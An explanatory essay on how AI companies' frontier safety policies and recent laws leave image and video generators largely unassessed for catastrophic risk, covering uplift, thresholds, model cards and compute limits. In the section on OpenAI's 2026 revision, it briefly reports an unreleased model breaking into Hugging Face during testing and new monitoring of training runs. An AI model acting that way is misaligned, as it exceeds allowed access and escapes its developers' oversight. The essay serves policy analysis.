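# Why frontier safety policies mostly leave out image and video generators, and whether they should

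## What frontier safety policies do and what image and video generators are

A frontier safety policy is an AI company's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. A media generator is an AI model that mainly produces images or video, with or without sound. Companies wrote their frontier safety policies for models that write text and code and carry out tasks on a computer, and they have released most media generators without a separate catastrophic-risk assessment. More recently, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, placed a new image generator under the biological safeguards that its policy requires for highly capable systems, according to the safety document released with the model in April 2026, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*.

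### How a policy works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) use different terms but describe roughly the same process, from choosing a danger to guard against to deciding whether a model can be released.

OpenAI's policy covers only severe harms, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It leaves lesser harms to the company's other rules. The 2025 version of the policy tracks three risk domains: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. A domain must pass five tests to be added. There must be a plausible causal path from the capability to the harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost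 with older tools, such as those of 2021. Finally, it must take effect immediately or have no feasible remedy. Nuclear and radiological weapons did not qualify, and OpenAI put them on a second list for further study.

Google's domains overlap with these. They include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and a domain for machine-learning research and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Google also includes harmful manipulation, which is not among OpenAI's three domains. It is the use of a model to change beliefs or behaviour deceptively or coercively, at a scale or in a setting where the damage could be severe.

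Within each domain, the company works out how a disaster could happen. A biological attack, for instance, requires someone to choose, obtain, produce and release an agent, and most people who tried would fail at one of these steps. A model becomes dangerous when it removes the obstacle that would have stopped them. This level of ability is the capability threshold, at which the policy requires extra safeguards. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to lead to severe harm along one of the paths Google has identified. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less than severe harms.

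OpenAI has two thresholds per domain, "High" and "Critical." In biology, a model reaches High when it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can run the whole production cycle through connected equipment without a human. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before releasing a High model and while still developing a Critical one. Because it had not yet specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, its 2025 rule was to halt further development.

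Google then runs what it calls early warning evaluations, in which testers give the model extra tools and computing power so that they don't underestimate what a determined user could do with it. It sets an alert threshold that a model should reach before the Critical Capability Level, because models may improve between full assessments. Google does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it first does a lighter check for important changes, looking at, among other things, the model's size, benchmark results and modality (the kinds of data it takes in and puts out).

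No company can ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed, so testers rely on proxies, such as expert-graded answers to technical questions, and somebody has to judge what the results mean. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it treated the reasoning version as High in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. By July 2026, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was treating all three models of a new family, including the smallest and cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and none as High in self-improvement. "Treated as High" therefore describes a decision about safeguards, and does not always mean that a test showed the model had crossed the threshold.

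The safeguards include security measures and deployment measures. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who had them could run the model without restrictions. Deployment measures limit what ordinary users can get from the model. They include training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring use, and banning accounts that keep making prohibited requests. With these safeguards in place, the company decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Google considers a model acceptable if it reaches none of the levels, and otherwise asks whether the safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough.

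### Uplift and its baseline

Most thresholds for misuse rest on the idea of uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that a model provides over what was already available. As a formula:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with what was already available)

Visual procedural uplift is help that comes from seeing how a task is done, in a diagram, an image sequence or a video.

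The second term is the baseline, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is over what it should include. In an example with invented numbers, a novice trying to make a dangerous substance has a 1% chance of success with textbooks and a search engine, 5% with the AI models already on the market, and 6% with a company's new model. The new model's uplift is 5 percentage points over textbooks and search, but 1 point over the existing AI models. If the company had set its threshold at 3 points, the new model would exceed it on the first baseline but not on the second.

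Suppose also that the new model is an unfiltered image generator that contributes a clear diagram. Its uplift is larger when text models are well filtered. If text models answer the same question freely, the diagram raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 6%, an uplift of 1 point. But if companies filter their text models so strongly that a novice using them succeeds only 1.5% of the time, and the image generator still raises that chance to 6%, its uplift is 4.5 points.

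The two companies handle the baseline differently. OpenAI's biology threshold sets it as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so it doesn't change as new models come out. Google considers other public models later, when one of its own has reached a misuse threshold and it is deciding whether to release that model. One factor is how capable and how well protected the other models are. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

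Measuring against a baseline fixed in the past can attribute danger to a new model that would exist without it, in which case holding the model back would protect nobody. But if the baseline moves with the market, risk can build up in steps that are each too small to count. For example, if five models in a row each added 1 point to the novice's chances, each would look harmless compared with the one before it, though together they would have added 5 points.

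### How image and video generators work

OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, which brought image generation to a wide public, are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a real picture x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ sets the proportions, from almost all noise near 0 to almost all picture near 1. The network is given the noisy version and a caption, and is trained to estimate the noise. After training on a very large number of examples, it can generate a picture from pure noise by removing a little of the estimated noise at a time until a picture that fits the caption is left. The first Sora, OpenAI's video model of February 2024, applied this procedure to blocks of video. It removed noise from many frames together, so objects kept their shape from one frame to the next.

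In these systems, a separate component called a text encoder turns the caption into lists of numbers, which the image network uses to determine what the picture should contain. The encoder does much less to make those contents correct, so older diffusion models were good at reproducing the look of a technical diagram, but the labels often came out as gibberish.

In native image generation, by contrast, a multimodal language model (one that handles images or sound as well as text) produces the picture itself. A language model writes by predicting the next token, a small unit of text, from all the tokens before it. If developers also cut images into tokens, the same network can predict those, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. GPT-4o, to which OpenAI added this ability in March 2025, works roughly this way. The weights that produce the image also hold what the network learned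 from text about subjects such as anatomy or engine parts. OpenAI (2025) reported that the model could follow detailed instructions and render text and instructional diagrams, and that this made it useful and risky in ways that earlier image models were not.

A company can also build an image model on top of a finished language model, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro Image, which takes in text and pictures and produces pictures. The *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, advertises the use of "Gemini's real-world knowledge" for complex infographics and historically accurate scenes. The card also gives a rough measure of how much that knowledge helps. Human raters compared pictures from five models, and Google DeepMind turned their preferences into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On factual accuracy in educational images, Gemini 3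 Pro Image scored 1169, OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 scored 1084 and an earlier Gemini image model scored 1050. Two models from the diffusion family, ByteDance's Seedream 4 and Black Forest Labs' Flux Kontext, scored 969 and 884. On the usual Elo scale, Gemini 3 Pro Image's 200-point lead over Seedream 4 means that raters prefer its pictures about three times in four.

Google made the comparison itself, and its new model had web search switched on, so some of the model's lead may come from looking things up. The order of the five is still what we would expect if a language model's knowledge carries over into pictures. The same card lists blurry small text, confusion of left and right, and limited factuality among the model's weaknesses, so the knowledge carries over imperfectly.

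Image generators have since added search and reasoning. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that, according to OpenAI, can search the web and reason about a short request before generating the final image. Asked for a poster on how a heart valve works, such a system can work out what the valve's parts are and the order in which they move before it draws anything.

Video generators have changed in the same way. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, the launch post for a video model released in May 2026, includes a sample prompt for a scientifically accurate explainer of protein folding in clay animation. The model accepts text, images, audio and video and returns video with sound. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes it as a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It could also use diffusion, since Sora combined the two. For safety, the method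 of generating the picture matters less than whether the generator draws on a language model's knowledge. The card lists complex motion and perfectly accurate text as remaining difficulties.

Image output is also easy to confuse with image input. A model with image input can interpret a picture, such as a photograph of a failed experiment that a user uploads to ask what went wrong, while a model with image output can make one, such as a diagram of the apparatus. Many language models can interpret images but not make them. Support can also vary by medium within a single product. The specifications for Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* list images as input only and video as both input and output. A company that tests how well its language model interprets laboratory photographs has learned something about misuse, but it has not tested a media generator.

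### The market in late 2026

OpenAI's current image generator is ChatGPT Images 2.6, released on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that users generate 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the company's interface for developers. The new version also makes short looping animations, so image and video generators are no longer clearly distinct.

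Google responded a day later with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced 15-second clips and a 30% price cut. The clips are 50% longer than before, and users can revise them over several rounds of conversation, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. Top-tier subscribers get the model in the Gemini app, and anyone can try some of its features free in two other Google products. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* also lists Nano Banana for images, Veo for cinematic video and Genie for interactive worlds that users can move around in.

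OpenAI has shut down Sora, the best-known video generator of 2024 and 2025. According to a notice on *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the launch post for the second version, the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. Developers had until 24 September to move their software elsewhere, and *Sora API終了はいつ* (AIUU, 2026), a Japanese guide to the shutdown, listed Veo and two Chinese models, Kling and Seedance, as alternatives. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported an attempt to bring the technology back. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying the details in *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), said OpenAI was in talks to let a film-tools startup co-founded by Bill Peebles, Sora's former research head, adapt and sell the model. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get the model's weights.

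Tencent released the weights of its video model HunyuanVideo in December 2024, and Alibaba released those of Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2 in 2025. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models privately, without the filters, monitoring and account bans that hosted services rely on.

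## How image and video generators come to be left out

Neither OpenAI's policy nor Google's excludes image and video generators by name, but generators are still left out indirectly. A generator may not fit the company's definition of a frontier model, or the company may not expect it to pose the dangers the policy tracks. Sometimes a threshold is written with chatbots in mind, and sometimes the company relies on tests of a related text model. In a few cases the company publishes nothing on the question, so outsiders can't tell whether it judged the generator safe or never assessed it.

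### "Frontier" as a word for general-purpose models

The first industry-wide promises covered image generators. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test whether new models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The commitments applied to models more powerful than the best then on the market, which they listed as GPT-4 and several others for language, and DALL·E 2 for images. They therefore covered any image generator clearly better than DALL·E 2, regardless of its ability with text.

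In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised to publish frontier safety policies. The commitments defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models. This definition no longer included a separate standard for images, so an image generator counted as frontier only if it could perform as wide a range of tasks as language models, and none came close in 2024.

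Google uses a similar definition in the glossary of its 2026 policy. A frontier model must "display significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinctive tasks. Its "agentic and reasoning-based general capabilities" must also come near or exceed those of other Google models. Veo fits this definition poorly because it makes cinematic video and neither acts as an agent nor returns written reasoning. Under the policy, Google "may" run its lighter check on models that are not at the frontier, to see whether they need a full assessment, but it sets no conditions under which it must.

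Microsoft built the same assumption into its screening. Under the policy it published in February 2025, it uses benchmark results in areas such as general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, and advanced software engineering to decide which models need closer inspection. A model that produces only images can't take most of those tests as they stand, so it can't score high enough to trigger that inspection.

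OpenAI's rule is more open-ended. Its Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risk. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agentic systems that advance the frontier, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for instance because OpenAI releases the weights or adds a major feature. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. None of these criteria depends on the kind of output a model produces, and image generation would seem to count as a major feature when added to a language model.

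Such a rule is hard to apply because someone has to estimate how dangerous a model could be before anyone has tested it, to decide whether to test it. The estimate is fairly easy for a new language model, because OpenAI has tested many earlier ones and can extrapolate from the results. It had no comparable results for video generators when it released its first one, so it had to rely on an argument to make the decision.

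### Dangers that a video tool is thought not to pose

In December 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *Sora System Card*, published that month, reported no evidence that Sora posed a significant risk in any of these categories except persuasion. OpenAI reasoned that the other risks come mainly from models that deal with "computer systems, scientific knowledge, or autonomous decision-making", and that a video generator currently did none of this.

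This is hard to dispute for cyberattacks and autonomy, because Sora returned a clip of at most 20 seconds and could not run a command or pursue a plan. It is less clear for biological weapons, where the answer depends on whether a video generator can provide scientific knowledge. In the same card, OpenAI called Sora a foundation for models that can "understand and simulate the real world". That doesn't contradict its argument, since a model could simulate a splash of water quite well and still provide no useful knowledge about growing a pathogen. But it does show that the argument was about Sora as it stood in 2024, which OpenAI acknowledged by writing "currently".

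OpenAI tested Sora at length, but mostly for other risks. Between September and December 2024, outside testers in nine countries produced more than 15,000 generations. They looked for sexual and violent material, self-harm, illegal content and misinformation, and for ways around the filters. OpenAI's internal evaluations covered nudity, deceptive election content, self-harm and violence. For biology, OpenAI gave the argument about scope but no test result.

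OpenAI accepted that Sora could pose a persuasion risk through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering. It blocked likenesses of well-known public figures and added provenance measures (metadata, watermarks and fingerprinting). Four months later it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, saying the risk did not meet its criteria for severe harm. Persuasion was the only category in which OpenAI had seen a possible danger from Sora, and the 2024 argument had already ruled out most of the others. The framework still applied to video generators in principle, but it no longer tracked any danger that OpenAI thought they could pose.

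OpenAI released its next video model under the shortened list. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework and lists political persuasion as a category of forbidden content. To test its filters, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model without refusals. The filters blocked 95.5% of the resulting videos that broke the rules on political persuasion and let through 98.7% of the harmless ones.

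These figures measure how well OpenAI enforces a content rule. Testing a model against a capability threshold for persuasion would require a different experiment, measuring how much the videos changed viewers' minds compared with a text or an ordinary advertisement. OpenAI had no such threshold by then, so it had no reason under its policy to run that experiment.

### A manipulation threshold written for conversations

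Google still tracks manipulation, which would seem to be the domain that best fits generated video. But its threshold describes a different situation, in which a model can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", and this could reasonably result in additional harm at severe scale.

Those words suit a chatbot that tries to influence one person over many exchanges. When someone uses a model to fabricate a clip of a general announcing an attack, the people the clip is meant to deceive never interact with the model. Gemini Omni lets users revise a video through conversation, but that conversation is still with the video's maker, not its audience.

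An evaluator who starts from the threshold's current wording would naturally have volunteers talk with a model and compare their opinions before and after, which can't be done with a video generator. The wording could be read more loosely, so that watching a model's output counts as interacting with it. Google also calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially. It recommends only moderate security at this level because harm from manipulation builds up slowly and society can defend itself against it. This reasoning fits a chatbot that manipulates people over weeks better than it fits a fake that spreads in an afternoon.

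Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has no such limit. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale, whether the help comes as text, a diagram or a video. The threshold would therefore cover a generator if it showed a novice how to perform the decisive step. Google measures uplift against a baseline without generative AI, so it could not object at this stage that chatbots already give the same help. A stand-alone generator is more likely to be excluded by the definition of a frontier model than by the wording of this threshold.

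Legal requirements have brought manipulation back into OpenAI's safety policies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories and mentions influence operations and election interference. The document sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release. A video generator could therefore be exceptionally good at producing election propaganda without crossing any manipulation threshold.

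### Image models that rely on a text model's results

Unlike Veo, Google's newer image generators are built on Gemini language models, which Google's policy plainly covers. Google counts versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. An image generator made from a language model can therefore count as a version of it, in which case it needs additional testing only if it has changed enough to matter.

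The card for Gemini 3 Pro Image, from November 2025, is an example. Under the heading "Frontier Safety Assessment", Google DeepMind reports that it evaluated Gemini 3 Pro, the underlying language model, and found that the model reached no Critical Capability Level. Elsewhere in the card, it writes that "we perform testing following the guidelines" of the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind may also have tested the image model, but if so, it did not publish the results.

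The frontier safety result in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) comes from a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The image model is built on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller language model, but Google DeepMind evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro because it was the most generally capable model at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached no Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind's assessments indicated that the image model was "likely to perform similarly", so the company was confident that the image model was unlikely to reach one either. Google DeepMind gave no figures for this comparison.

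Under this reasoning, the strongest model in a family sets an upper bound, so if it falls short of a threshold, the weaker ones should too. This is sensible for capabilities that depend on knowledge, because a smaller model is unlikely to contain more knowledge of virology than a larger one. Without some rule of this kind, Google would also have to repeat a long assessment for every variant it sells.

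But the bound holds only for abilities that both models have. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers in text, so testing its answers can't show what a novice would gain from a labelled drawing of the same procedure. The text model's score leaves out any uplift that visual instructions add, which could be zero but would have to be measured.

Google DeepMind's figures also give a reason to doubt that the ranking of language models carries over to images. The same card compares Gemini 3.1 Flash Image with the older Gemini 3 Pro Image, which builds on the larger Gemini 3 Pro. The newer generator scores higher on visual quality, with 1129 Elo points against 1043, and its lead grows slightly when it can think and search first. The two are about equal on the factual accuracy of infographics, where the newer one scores 1074 without those aids and 1114 with them, against 1102 for the older one. General capability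 in text is evidently a poor guide to which generator makes the better picture. For weapons assistance, a picture's scientific content probably matters more than its visual quality, so this objection is weaker than the one about output, though the infographic scores do bear on content.

### Model cards that report no frontier assessment

Google's reporting on its video models changed within a year. Its *Veo 3 Model Card*, published in May 2025, covered severe risks in two sentences. Google found little evidence of risks from self-replication, tool use and cybersecurity, and "limited domain specific capability" for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Veo 3 could make deepfakes, but worse ones than dedicated deepfake tools make.

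The list of dangers in the Veo 3 model card looks like that of a frontier safety policy, and Google evidently checked the model against it. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results before the release. However, Google did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework or explain how testers elicited the weapons capability, what "limited" meant, or how far the model was from a Critical Capability Level. Any domain-specific capability is slightly surprising in a diffusion model trained on video, images and sound, and a reader can't tell from the card whether the finding refers to accurate pictures of equipment or to something more.

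The Gemini Omni Flash card of May 2026 has no equivalent of those two sentences. In it, Google DeepMind describes human and automated red teaming, ethics and safety reviews, and production filters. The company names deliberate misuse and accidental failures in ordinary use as its two areas of concern. It also held back the ability to change what people say in an existing video until it better understands how to offer this safely. The card links to the frontier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro but gives no result from that report and doesn't explain how it applies to the video model.

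This is odd, because Omni is the more general system. Google DeepMind calls it a combination of "Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models" and a step towards models that can create anything from any input. Google's definition of a frontier model gives more reason to assess Omni than Veo 3. The card is compatible with at least three explanations. Google may regard the Gemini results as covering Omni, as with the image models, may consider Omni outside the definition, or may have assessed it without publishing the result.

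Neither company is clearly breaking its own policy here. Google promises to share information with governments when a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but it makes no general promise to publish every assessment. OpenAI's commitment is stronger, since its policy provides for publishing the scope of testing and the results in each tracked category for "major deployments". Most people would call Sora 2 a major deployment, since it came with its own app. But if OpenAI had decided that the model had no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, it had no results to publish, and its policy doesn't require it to announce such a decision.

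### What the laws cover

Governments have since written their own definitions, which sort models largely by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition resembles the Seoul one, but the European Commission reads it more broadly. Under its guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission acknowledged that image and video generators have a narrower range of uses than language models, but reasoned that they can still produce material for many different tasks.

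Passing 10²³ operations mainly brings duties about documentation and copyright. Only general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must be assessed for severe dangers, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to this class above 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the class, and may consider the kinds of input and output the model handles, among other criteria. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, requires such an assessment to cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its description of manipulation covers persuasion and deception aimed at large populations or at important decision-makers. The description treats repeated exchanges with a model as a particular concern but doesn't require them, and a campaign of fake videos fits it better than Google's threshold.

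California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model, in turn, is one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A developer of frontier models must publish a safety framework if its annual revenue is above $500 million.

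The Californian law also limits what counts as a catastrophic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A deadly panic that someone starts with a fake video would not qualify, because a person, not the model, commits the act. The law also disregards information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which would excuse a generator that only redrew a textbook diagram.

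New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definitions, including a requirement that training had cost more than $100 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed to amend it to more closely match California's law. The amended act uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

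Companies rarely publish the training compute of their video models, but a rough calculation shows where these thresholds lie. For a given cluster of chips,

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Meta trained Movie Gen, a video generator with 30 billion parameters that it presented in October 2024, on up to 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision used for training, and developers typically get around 40% of that in practice. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second, Meta's cluster would reach the thresholds after these times:

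| Threshold | Legal effect | Time on 6,144 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU: normally a general-purpose model, if it generates language, images or video | 11 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU: presumed systemic risk, severe dangers must be assessed | 47 days |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York: frontier model, if it is also a foundation model | 471 days |

A serious video generator of 2024 passed the lowest threshold almost as soon as training began. It could plausibly have come near the middle one, depending on how long the whole cluster ran, but it stayed far below the highest. Budgets explain this, rather than anything inherent in video. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, so a company could train a video generator on that scale if it wanted to.

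The calculation is different for generators built on language models. California counts the compute used for the original training run together with that used for any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. If a language model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, an image generator made from it starts above the threshold, even if the additional training took little compute. It may still fall outside the law if a model that returns only pictures lacks "generality of output". The state laws therefore reach image generators built on language models much sooner than stand-alone video models, and these image generators probably also contain more scientific knowledge.

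OpenAI's two documents show how far a company's policy can differ from the law. The Frontier Governance Framework covers the models defined in California and EU law, and so depends on compute. The Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy, doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, as OpenAI points out, so it could cover a small image generator that the law leaves out. But the law can cover less severe harm. The Frontier Governance Framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm, so a disaster on the scale of a single plane crash could count under the law but not under the company's policy.

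### The companies compared

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies at the end of 2025. Its list included OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. It did not include the firms that specialise in media, such as Midjourney, Runway and Black Forest Labs, or ByteDance and Kuaishou, the Chinese companies behind Seedance and Kling. None of these five signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 either.

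In the table below, "none known" means that no published assessment has been found. A company may have run tests without publishing them.

| Company | Media generators | Frontier safety policy | Assessment of a media generator under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sora, ChatGPT Images | Yes | Sora: ruled out by argument, apart from persuasion. Sora 2: none reported. ChatGPT Images 2.0: yes, with safeguards for High biological capability |
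| Google | Veo, Gemini image models, Gemini Omni | Yes | Veo 3: brief findings that don't refer to the policy. Gemini 3 Pro Image and 3.1 Flash Image: results of text models. Omni Flash: none reported |
| Meta | Movie Gen | Yes | None known |
| xAI | Grok Imagine | Yes | None known |
| Microsoft | MAI-Image | Yes | None known |
| Amazon | Nova Canvas, Nova Reel | Yes | None known |
| Midjourney | Midjourney | Not on METR's 2025 list | None known |
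| Runway | Gen-4 | Not on METR's 2025 list | None known |
| Black Forest Labs | Flux | Not on METR's 2025 list | None known |
| ByteDance | Seedream, Seedance | Not on METR's 2025 list | None known |
| Kuaishou | Kling | Not on METR's 2025 list | None known |

The specialists have no frontier safety policies, so the way Google or OpenAI words a threshold doesn't affect them. Some of them compete directly with the large companies, which is why Google DeepMind compares its image models with Seedream and Flux. Even if Google and OpenAI applied their policies to all their media generators, a good part of the market would still not be covered by any such policy. The EU's rules could reach the specialists, since they apply to anyone who offers a model in Europe, but the duty to assess severe dangers would normally begin only when a model's training used 10²⁵ operations.

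### OpenAI's revision of its rules in 2026

OpenAI is the company most likely to change what its safety policy covers soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI was responding to Astra, a new language model that might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and to an unreleased model that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

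Both events, and the measures that followed, concern models that act on computers. OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its language model Sol. According to Constantin, the monitoring samples every token a model processes, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any "frontier reinforcement learning training run", and announced that the company was working on a framework to codify this.

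The old framework stayed in use in the meantime. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* classified Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. The company had called that framework "the foundation" of its approach in May, when it announced the governance document (OpenAI, 2026). No new version appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges OpenAI's safeguards by stage, from containing models during research to preventing misuse after release.

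The latest published rule on scope still appears to be the one from April 2025, with its "plausible chance" test. That test was broad enough for OpenAI to bring ChatGPT Images 2.0 under its biological safeguards without rewording the test. A narrower test could exclude some models. If OpenAI carried the phrase about frontier reinforcement learning into the new framework as a condition for assessment, a video generator trained mainly by removing noise from clips could be left out, however capable it became. An image generator built on a language model would probably still be covered, because that language model would already have had this kind of training.

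## The view that the exclusion is right

No company appears to have published a full defence of limiting its frontier safety policy to text and agentic models. The reasons are scattered across system cards, footnotes and commentary, and most concern something narrower, such as a single video model or the persuasive power of chatbots. Together they amount to five arguments. These address different dangers, such as weapons and propaganda, so the exclusion is justified only if several of them hold.

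### A generator cannot act

OpenAI's case for Sora in 2024 relied partly on what a video tool cannot do. The simplest version of this argument is that severe harm requires a system that can plan, run code or act, and a media generator can do none of these things, so it cannot cause severe harm.

The premise about what generators can do is empirical and still mostly true. Video models are not going to break into power grids. The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 does a kind of planning, but only for the picture it is making.

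The other premise is false as a general claim about severe harm. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI distinguishes a malicious user, who uses a model to cause harm, from a misaligned model, which causes harm by itself. It accepts a lack of autonomous ability as a reason for confidence only against the misaligned model. A malicious user does the planning and acting, and needs the model only for whatever they lack. Someone can learn to make a poison from a textbook, even though a textbook can't act either. A generator's inability to act therefore rules out AI self-improvement and nearly all cyberattacks, but it doesn't rule out harm from weapons or deception.

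A better version of the defenders' argument is that a novice needs someone to talk to, because laboratory work goes wrong in ways no diagram covers and the novice then needs a diagnosis. The examples in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fit this view. Its lowest tier of weapons capability includes "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters". The next tier is for detailed help comparable to direct contact with an expert, good enough for successful troubleshooting. A generator that returns one clear diagram per request would seem to belong in the lowest tier.

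The claim that a picture cannot replace a conversation is empirical, and it is more plausible for a stand-alone video generator than for an image generator inside a chatbot, where a user can upload a photograph of a failed attempt and ask for a corrected drawing. Defenders of the exclusion would answer that the language model diagnoses the failure in that case, and the policy already covers the language model.

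Defenders of the exclusion can say much the same about agents that use generators as tools, for instance to fake a video call while breaking into a company. The agent is the dangerous part, and OpenAI already tests its models with the best supporting software available. This seems right, provided the testers give the agent a video generator.

### A text model or the web already gives the same help

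Frontier safety policies focus on uplift, the help a model gives beyond what is already available, so a picture of something anyone can already look up should count for little. This argument assumes that only uplift should matter, which is a policy choice. It also makes two empirical assumptions: that a text model or the web already provides whatever a generator could show, and that seeing a procedure adds little to reading about it.

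OpenAI (2023) reasoned similarly in the first version of its framework, which rated a model "Low" for weapons if the information it gave was about as useful as textbooks and search engines, because such a model barely changed the existing situation. An image generator that redraws a published figure would be Low by that standard. Real footage of many laboratory techniques is also easy to find online.

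The argument based on text models is harder to reconcile with the policies. OpenAI and Google both measure uplift against baselines that exclude today's chatbots, so neither can argue that its image generator falls below a threshold because its chatbot already offers the same help.

OpenAI does take other companies' models into account when it chooses safeguards. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous system with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

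Even without these rules, the argument would depend on whether the text model answers. An image model that draws a step the text model refuses to explain provides uplift, so the argument gets weaker as companies filter their text models better. Defenders can point to unfiltered open-weight text models, but these help their case only if they can explain the step about as well as the image does.

Defenders' best reply depends on whether the generator draws on a language model. If it doesn't, it probably can't supply the missing step, and its diagram will look convincing but be wrong. If it does, the company has already assessed and protected that language model, and those protections also cover the generator.

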